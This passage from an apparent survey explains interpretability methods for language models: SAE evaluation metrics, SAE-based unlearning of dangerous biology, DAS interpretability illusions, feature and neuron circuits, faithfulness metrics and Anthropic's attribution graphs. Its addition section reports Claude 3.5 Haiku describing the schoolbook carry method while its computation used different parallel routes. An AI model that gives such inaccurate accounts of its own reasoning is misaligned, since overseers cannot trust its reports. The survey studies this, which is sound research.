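A_biased and A_ablated are the classifier's accuracies before and after ablation, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. Putting the accuracies from SHIFT into this formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. SCR covers four pairs of professions, where the unwanted signal is gender, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where it is sentiment.

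Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which doesn't need biased data, starts with one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. The researchers ablate the features most important for one class. The score for that class is the drop in its probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other classes. If ablating the accountant features lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the others by 2, the accountant score is 0.23.

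In most SAE designs, SCR scores got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, though the Matryoshka design generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept into more features, so ablating a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. The pattern persisted when more features were ablated, which suggests that larger dictionaries also separated concepts less cleanly.

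Chanin recommends dropping both metrics, based on tests that ablated 500 features at a time. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the usual ranking of SAE designs broke down at 500, though it was stable between 5 and 50. The objection may therefore apply less to their main results, which use 20. Another weakness of TPP is that SAEs trained on a randomly initialized Pythia 1B scored higher on it than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the random model's less accurate probes and advise against comparing TPP scores between models.

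### Unlearning dangerous biology

Unlearning means removing a model's knowledge of one subject while keeping the rest. Karvonen and colleagues adapted a method from Farrell, Lau and Conmy's 2024 paper, *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They looked for features that were often active on texts about dangerous biology from the WMDP-bio dataset but rarely active on Wikipedia articles. They selected 10 or 20 of these features and set each one to a value between −25 and −200 whenever it became active.

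They measure side effects with questions from the knowledge test MMLU on American history, geography, computer science and human aging. They discard every setting that keeps less than 99% of the model's accuracy on these questions, then report the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology among the rest. The score is therefore the best result from up to 16 settings with almost no measured side effects, not a typical one.

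SAEs from earlier layers scored best. At the last layers tested (19 in Gemma 2 2B and 31 in Gemma 2 9B), scores were close to zero for every dictionary size. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough for a meaningful test on only one of the available unlearning datasets, so the results cover a single subject.

None of the four MMLU subjects is ordinary biology, so an edit could score very well even if it erased harmless knowledge of cells and viruses along with the dangerous material. The selection rule makes such an edit fairly likely, since general biology features are also rare on Wikipedia. The model may also still have the knowledge elsewhere but answer badly because the large negative values disrupt it whenever biology comes up.

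### Dictionaries built from known answers

A poor editing score could mean that the SAE is bad or that the model doesn't store the concepts separately. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by running the same test on a supervised dictionary, built from directions for attributes they already know matter. If the supervised dictionary succeeds where the SAE fails, the problem lies with the SAE.

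Makelov, Lange and Nanda made this comparison in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They used the same name-completion task as Munigety's later experiment, which other researchers had already studied in detail in GPT-2 small. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the main limitation is that someone has to understand the task first. Later work by Venhoff and colleagues automates part of the process. SAEBench's RAVEL score of 0.87 serves the same purpose, because it shows that Gemma's activations allow fairly selective edits.

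### Edits through an unused path

Supervision has its own risk, because a method trained to produce the right answer may find a way to do so that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch an activation along only one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, patching along v means

new x = x + (v · x′ − v · x) v

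where x is the current activation and x′ is the one from another input.

One example is a network that copies its input. For an input of 1, its three hidden units have the values (1, 0, 1), and the output is 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

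Patching from an input of 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5), along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives new hidden values of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the answer. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes it into the second, which is normally inactive.

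Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer for the position of the repeated name. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. The layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Removing the part of the direction in those dimensions reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine, a similar step reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

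### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a real representation can easily overlap with dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction that loses much of its effect when those dimensions are removed isn't necessarily false.

They support this with the copying network. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the genuine one, but removing the part that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shortened vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the genuine direction.

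The calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues' test requires scaling it to length 1, because the test patches along the whole line through the vector. The hidden values then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the genuine direction passes. But the false direction leaves a remainder on the same line and passes too, so the copying network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues say that the roles of the network's units are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange them.

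Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they count this as a failure to find anything. They report rates of around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one that accounts for nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. This is reasonable, and the stronger evidence is that the whole layer had almost no effect of its own. Both groups can accept that result, but they disagree about whether the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out or the patch creates a signal the model doesn't have. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation implausible because it would have to occur in many MLP layers.

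### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) examines this comparison between part and whole more generally. Suppose an activation has two numbers that both add to the score for an answer, and switching inputs changes them by +3 and −2. Copying the whole activation raises the score by 1, while copying only the first number raises it by 3. The second effect is larger because it leaves out the −2, so it doesn't show that the first number isolates the concept better.

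DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On all 100 test pairs for RAVEL's task of changing a city's language, a direction trained this way in Llama 3.2 3B moved the answer further than replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, making the effect of replacing the input the target. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect at the last state before the output close to that target. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine is somewhat inflated, with an effect of 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

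How often trained edits use the wrong path in ordinary models is still uncertain. Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the main directions of variation at that point in the model. In an unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of its remaining successes on subject-verb agreement depended on later neurons working outside their normal range. In Pythia 6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes under a milder restriction did. Because these searches had to avoid the most likely genuine routes, 30% is closer to a worst case than a typical rate.

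These experiments used trained directions, not SAE features. RAVEL's mask could have the same problem, because it also learns from the desired answers. SHIFT is less likely to have it, because people chose which features to ablate by looking at what each one responded to and promoted, without optimizing the edit's result. To test an edit with a learned mask, researchers can copy the whole activation at the same token and check whether copying only the selected features has a larger effect.

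## Do small sets of features account for a model's behaviour on a task?

Small sets of features do account for a model's behaviour on a few narrow tasks. In a very small model, fewer than 100 SAE features account for most of the model's ability to match a verb to its subject. But in 2026 researchers got a similar result in a much larger model with about 200 ordinary neurons. A small set of features that reproduces a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with those features in particular.

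A circuit is a set of features or other model components, with their connections, that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. Testing a circuit is more demanding than ablating single features, because the circuit has to produce the behaviour with the rest of the model disabled.

### Finding a circuit for verb agreement

Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in the same 2024 paper as SHIFT. Their main test case was subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They used four sentence structures, including harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" rather than "do" because it agrees with "athlete", not the nearer noun "managers".

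Each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For "The parents", the partner is "The parent", and the output measure is

m = log P(are) − log P(is)

The researchers trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They treated each feature and each SAE's reconstruction error as a separate part of the model, called a node. The same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes.

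A node's effect is the change in m when its value on "The parents", a_clean, is replaced by its value on "The parent", a_patch. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every node. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all nodes at once:

effect ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) × ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes when a moves slightly away from a_clean. The estimate needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

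Attribution patching fails when the effect of a small change is a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Suppose m = 2 × min(a, 1), and a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on its partner. Patching lowers m from 2 to 0. But at a = 2 the gradient is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values:

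effect ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) × average of ∂m/∂a between a_patch and a_clean

In the example, the gradient is 2 on the half of the path below 1 and 0 on the other half. The average is 1, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, which is correct. Marks and colleagues used ten points. They found that attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

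They then built and tested the circuit:

1. Average each node's estimated effect over the training pairs, and keep the nodes whose effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
2. Estimate how much each earlier node u affects m through each later node d, using (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u_patch − u_clean). Keep the connections, or edges, that exceed a second threshold.
3. Set every node outside the circuit to its average value at that token position, and run the model on new prompts.

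Step 3 tests the choice of nodes. It doesn't test the edges, which remain estimates.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps:

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty score) / (full score − empty score)

The full score is the average of m in the intact model, and the empty score is the average when every node is ablated. If the full score is 4.0, the empty score is 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.3, then the circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

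To measure completeness, researchers ablate the circuit instead and apply the same formula to the rest of the model. If the rest scores 0.85, the result is (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.1. A low result is good because it means the rest of the model can hardly do the task without the circuit. If the result were high, the researchers would have missed another route to the answer.

The earlier toy model with the score 2 × max(A, C) shows why both measures are necessary. A circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1, but it is incomplete, because the rest of the model still contains C and also has a faithfulness of 1. Ablating a single feature that every route depends on would produce a low completeness number, so that measure isn't enough by itself either.

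### Fewer than 100 features in Pythia

Marks and colleagues found that circuits of fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, averaged over the four structures. Explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. The gap was similar for completeness. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

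These circuits include reconstruction errors as well as features. The errors made up only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but each error node is a vector of 512 numbers, so it can carry far more information than one feature. Performance collapsed when the residual stream's error nodes were removed, and fell less when those of the attention and MLP outputs were removed. The features alone therefore don't account for the behaviour. The completeness result is stronger evidence for the features, because ablating a few nodes disabled the model even when all the errors stayed in place.

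The faithfulness measurements also start at layer 2, leaving the earliest layers intact. Early features mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the training sentences, so there was no reason to expect those features to carry over. Pythia 70M has only six layers, so the test excludes a good part of the model.

The circuit that people examined in detail was much less faithful. For agreement across a relative clause, as in the athlete example, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Its features suggest a sensible procedure. Some detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the clause and help carry the subject's number to the verb. But the circuit this explains recovers only about a fifth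 of the model's performance.

A circuit's size also depends on the threshold. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied the method to garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misread at first. For two types of sentence, the circuits had 65 and 155 features in Pythia 70M, and 182 and 179 in Gemma 2 2B. These counts exclude features that were hard to interpret, and the threshold for Gemma was slightly higher, partly to limit the labelling work.

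### Relevance patching

Attribution patching becomes less reliable in deeper models, and integrated gradients takes more computation. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, proposed relevance patching, which keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a different coefficient ρ:

effect ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) × ρ

They calculate ρ by working backwards through the model while holding some quantities constant, such as the attention weights and the divisor in each normalization step. Suppose an activation is the single number 4, and normalization divides it by its own size to give 1. Increasing the 4 slightly still gives 1, so the gradient is zero, and attribution patching gives an estimate of zero for the effect of removing the activation. With the divisor fixed at 4, the coefficient is 1/4 and the estimate is (0 − 4) × 1/4 = −1, which matches the real drop from 1 to 0.

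Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared two estimates of patching effects, attribution patching and relevance patching, with real patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. On verb agreement in Pythia 70M, the feature circuits found with relevance patching were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, without the ten steps that integrated gradients used.

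This means finding circuits takes less computation, but it doesn't independently confirm the features, because the researchers reused the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained. Their feature and neuron circuits were also about the same sizes as before.

### SAE features on a shared benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has two separate competitions. One compares ways of finding circuits made of attention heads, MLPs and their connections. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes so that the results don't depend on one threshold. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.03 for the integrated-gradients methods and 0.75 for random circuits. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), later entries improved some results by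 averaging several methods or by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts.

The benchmark's result for SAE features comes from the other competition, which tests whether part of an activation represents a particular concept, such as the carried digit in addition. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, while 30 + 47 requires no carry. If some features represent this digit, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer to the first from 42 to 32.

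Mueller and colleagues compared DAS, which learns new directions from the desired answers, with masks that select existing units. One mask selected SAE features, and another selected individual entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons. The table shows how often copying the chosen directions, features or neurons had the predicted effect in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Concept | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
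|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice science question | 88% | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Position of the right answer among the choices | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Carried digit in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |
| Country of a city | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |

At the best single layer, neurons and SAE features were nearly equal for the country (59% and 57%), but neurons were still clearly better for the answer's position (82% and 67%). The comparison with neurons is fairer than the one with DAS, since both masks were trained with the same method, and it shows no sign that SAE features are better units than neurons for these concepts.

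### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

The poor result for neurons in Pythia was partly due to how neurons were defined. An MLP computes a long list of values, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes the results into a shorter output vector. Marks and colleagues counted the numbers in the output vector as neurons, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the values before the mixing. Because the nonlinear function acts on each of these values separately, training favours giving each one a distinct role. This pressure doesn't apply to the individual numbers in the output vector.

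On the same verb-agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, this change made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but relevance patching closed the gap to SAEs trained on MLP outputs. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. The experiment ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept moving information between words.

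Arora and colleagues also removed connections between the 1,000 most important neurons. Keeping about 100,000 connections preserved over 80% of the performance, so a circuit with few neurons can still be far too complicated for a person to read.

For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found 257 important neurons and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", matching the steps Anthropic had found with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a prompt. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' descriptions. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, steering one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital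 to the state.

The 200 neurons in Llama and the 100 features in Pythia come from very different models, so the numbers don't show which unit is more efficient. In a direct comparison within Llama, the SAE gave no clear advantage over MLP neurons. Features may still be easier to interpret. Crowdworkers rated Pythia's features as more interpretable than its neurons, and SHIFT didn't work with neurons because they were too hard to interpret. But both of these comparisons used the weaker definition of a neuron.

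### The replacement value helps define the task

Faithfulness depends on what researchers put in place of the components they remove. Setting a component to zero removes all its information, while an average or patched value removes only what varies between prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with the name-completion task. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to work out that the next word should be a name and then choose the right one. Average values can leave the first piece of information in place, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Similarly, the circuits that Marks and colleagues found explain the choice between "are" and "is", but not why the model expects a verb.

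The best-known circuit for name completion in GPT-2 small originally had a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues changed details of the test, such as whether to ablate components or connections and whether to do so at every token. Scores ranged from below zero to above 100%, depending on the combination. They also varied greatly between prompts, so the average was a poor guide to the score on any one prompt.

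Faithfulness also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the circuit scores 3.0 and 0.5, and the empty circuit scores zero on both. Averaging the scores first gives a faithfulness of 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Calculating faithfulness for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), the conclusion depends on which values replace the neurons' own. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3 0.6B that affected its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost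 nothing, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on the neurons, but they showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital, which a comparison with random neurons would not have revealed.

### Other components can compensate

Removing part of a model can change what the remaining parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual attention heads in Pythia 1B on a million tokens of text. When many of the heads in the later layers were ablated individually, the components after them partly made up for the loss.

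A backup component can have almost no effect while the main one is working, so attribution patching on the intact model may miss it. A completeness test can reveal the omission, because the backup takes over when researchers ablate the circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) improves circuits by removing the main circuit, looking for components that have become important, and adding them to the circuit.

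These components may not be switching on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the judgement. The researchers gradually changed the signal in these neurons, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the opposite signal (λ = −1). They found that a later component's contribution to the right judgement roughly followed a straight line:

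contribution = b + γλ

Suppose b = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model, the component contributes −2, which pushes the model away from the right judgement. When the signal disappears, the component contributes 1 and seems to compensate for the loss, even though its response to the signal, γ, hasn't changed.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues propose this as a general explanation of compensation, but the evidence for that is still limited because they mostly studied one task and chose components linked to words about truth or falsehood.

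Leaving out components that oppose the right answer can also help a circuit outperform the full model. On the benchmark's name-completion task, one method's circuits for Gemma 2 2B had an average faithfulness of 3.2 across circuit sizes. Such omissions can raise the score this far, but the resulting circuit describes the whole model's behaviour poorly.

### Narrow prompts and competing circuits

Most of these circuits come from prompts built on a few templates. Arora and colleagues found each of theirs with 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others of the same kind. A result on one template is not evidence about verb agreement in general. Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a phrase like "near the cars" overlapped a lot, but that both had less in common with the circuits for the other two structures.

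More than one circuit can account for the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched networks small enough to examine thoroughly and found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. It also found that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

Larger models can also have more than one route to the same behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one route for verb agreement in Pythia 1B, consisting of one main attention head, neurons that strengthen the subject's number, and neurons that promote or oppose the matching verb. The paper does not present this as the complete mechanism, because another head and neurons active on prepositions also carry information about number.

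Yavuz tested small sets of neurons using two-step questions. For example, to reach the answer Scar, the villain of The Lion King, the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a prompt asking only for the first step. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of random neurons never did.

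Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the preference. In Qwen3 1.7B, for example, four neurons were enough to change the preference on the Lion King question. Such pairs of subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the results.

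If two separate groups of components can each change a model's answer, neither is the only possible explanation, and changing the answer isn't enough to justify a group's label. The same applies to SAE features. A faithful circuit is evidence that its nodes together carry enough information for the task, but not that each node does what its label describes.

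## Do feature circuits in large models survive direct tests?

Some feature circuits in large models have passed direct tests. In the best-known case, researchers replaced features for Texas with features for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as they had predicted from their diagram of the circuit. But their method produces useful diagrams for only about a quarter of prompts, and most tests check only the main steps of a circuit.

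The method comes from two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and measures its accuracy, mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time. Each circuit describes only how the model chose one token on one prompt.

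### A replacement model made of features

SAE features describe what an activation contains, but not how a layer computed it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, the feature values at layer k and the rebuilt MLP output at layer m are

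aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₘ = D₁→ₘ a₁ + D₂→ₘ a₂ + … + Dₘ→ₘ aₘ

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The matrix Eₖ is the encoder for layer k, and Dₖ→ₘ holds the directions that layer k's features write to layer m. Training minimizes the error in ŷ, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by ŷ, the CLT's reconstruction of that output. For the 18-layer model, the largest CLT had 10 million features, and its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

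Because the replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add back the reconstruction error at every layer and token, and they hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These patterns determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model because error terms make up for whatever the features miss, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only for the input the replacement model was built for. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

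### From features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model feed one another. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and likely output tokens. Because attention is fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is linear up to the threshold, so every connection has a definite size:

edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the value of feature s, and wₛₜ measures how strongly s's decoder directions drive feature t's encoder. All the edges into t sum to its value before the threshold.

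Suppose a "Texas" feature switches on only when its total input exceeds 5. It receives 6 from a "Dallas" feature, 2 from a "state" feature and 1 from an error term, so its value is 9. If researchers reverse the sign of the "Dallas" feature, the total becomes −6 + 2 + 1 = −3 and the "Texas" feature switches off. Researchers can therefore use the graph to predict how later features should change, as well as how the answer should change.

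Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning the least influential parts typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles. For example, they can group three features that are active on the word "digital" in different contexts if the only thing that matters for the prompt is that the word starts with D.

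### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both a two-step route and a direct one. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group that promotes names of capitals, which the researchers called "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activated "say Austin". In the direct route, "Dallas" features connected directly to "Austin" features.

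The researchers settled the labels and groups before running any interventions, then inhibited one group at a time in the original model:

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" almost unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

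For the swap, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph with "California" features in the middle. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention, mostly when the new features did not represent a US state.

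### Why the swap tests a chain of steps

Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge, as you would expect from the feature's label. In the Dallas experiment, you couldn't predict the answer "Sacramento" from the label "California" alone, because the answer also depends on the request for a capital, which the researchers left in place. The inhibition results add to this evidence by showing that the state and the request for a capital can change separately.

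The swap doesn't completely rule out the simpler explanation that "California" features promote "Sacramento" directly, just as "Texas" features had some direct connections to "Austin". A stricter test would insert the same features into prompts that ask for the state's governor or largest city. If the features represent the state, the model should answer each question correctly for California.

Part of the agreement between graph and experiment is also guaranteed. The researchers change a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, hold those outputs fixed, and recompute the later layers with attention also held fixed. The direct effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" then passes through nearly the same weights that were used to build the graph, so Ameisen and colleagues say it comes "for free". The informative results are the later effects, on "say Austin" and especially on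 the model's answer.

### Addition and the model's own explanation

For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had two main parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other handled only the last digits: a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated features for sums ending in 5. Together, "about 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

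When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition from people's explanations in its training data, and separately learned how to add.

Interventions supported the split between the two routes. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but hardly affected the estimate. The model output 98, which keeps the 9 in the tens place but ends in 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model output 91. So the graph predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the exact digit.

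A more impressive result came from a citation to the journal *Polymer*. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active just before the publication year, apparently because the model was adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with a feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The feature's label came from arithmetic problems, but it also predicted the feature's effect in a text with no written sum.

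The graph may still not be the best description of how models add. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with operations resembling trigonometry. Transcoders can break such a shape into many separate features, which look like entries in a lookup table.

### What the graphs leave out

The researchers roughly estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. They also say that the published cases are a biased selection of successes and that even these cover only a small part of what the model does.

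Error terms cause some of the failures. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so tracing stops wherever one appears. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

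Fixing the attention patterns hides another part of the computation. When asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered B. The graph showed that the model used a feature marking B as the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. In such cases, researchers most want to understand the missing attention step.

Grouping features by hand also involves judgement. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. A group called "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether a circuit found on one prompt also operates on another.

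The interventions are stronger than ordinary ablation, which sets features to zero. To change the answer, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values and activate new features well above their usual strength. They suspect they have to overcompensate because their groups of features capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. These choices make a positive result easier to get and raise the same concern as the Golden Gate demonstration, although a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

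### Repeating the Dallas test on open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a code library and a website that let anyone make these graphs for open models. The joint report describes several replications, all on small models. Gemma 2 2B also activated "Texas" features before "say Austin" features, but it had shortcuts from Dallas to Austin as well. In Llama 3.2 1B, changing features that track the ends of clauses changed how the model continued ambiguous sentences. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, which also processes images.

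The largest test of the state swap is by Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They grouped features by fixed rules rather than by hand, based on how each feature responds to a few related prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, they tried to change the answer for every US state to the capital of every other state, and ran similar swaps on three other kinds of question. Unlike Anthropic, they let attention change during the intervention. They counted a swap as successful if the start of the new answer appeared in the model's continuation.

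| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features at each layer as the labelled groups. In a second control, Birardi and Paulo chose features by their influence in the graph and ignored the labels. Changing these features altered only 4.2% of the state capitals, so the labelled groups' success doesn't come simply from changing influential features.

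They also compared their automatic groups with human-made groups for the Dallas graph. In 49 tests, one starting from each state other than Texas, they tried to change the answer to Austin. The automatic groups succeeded 40 times, the human-made groups 38 times, and random features never.

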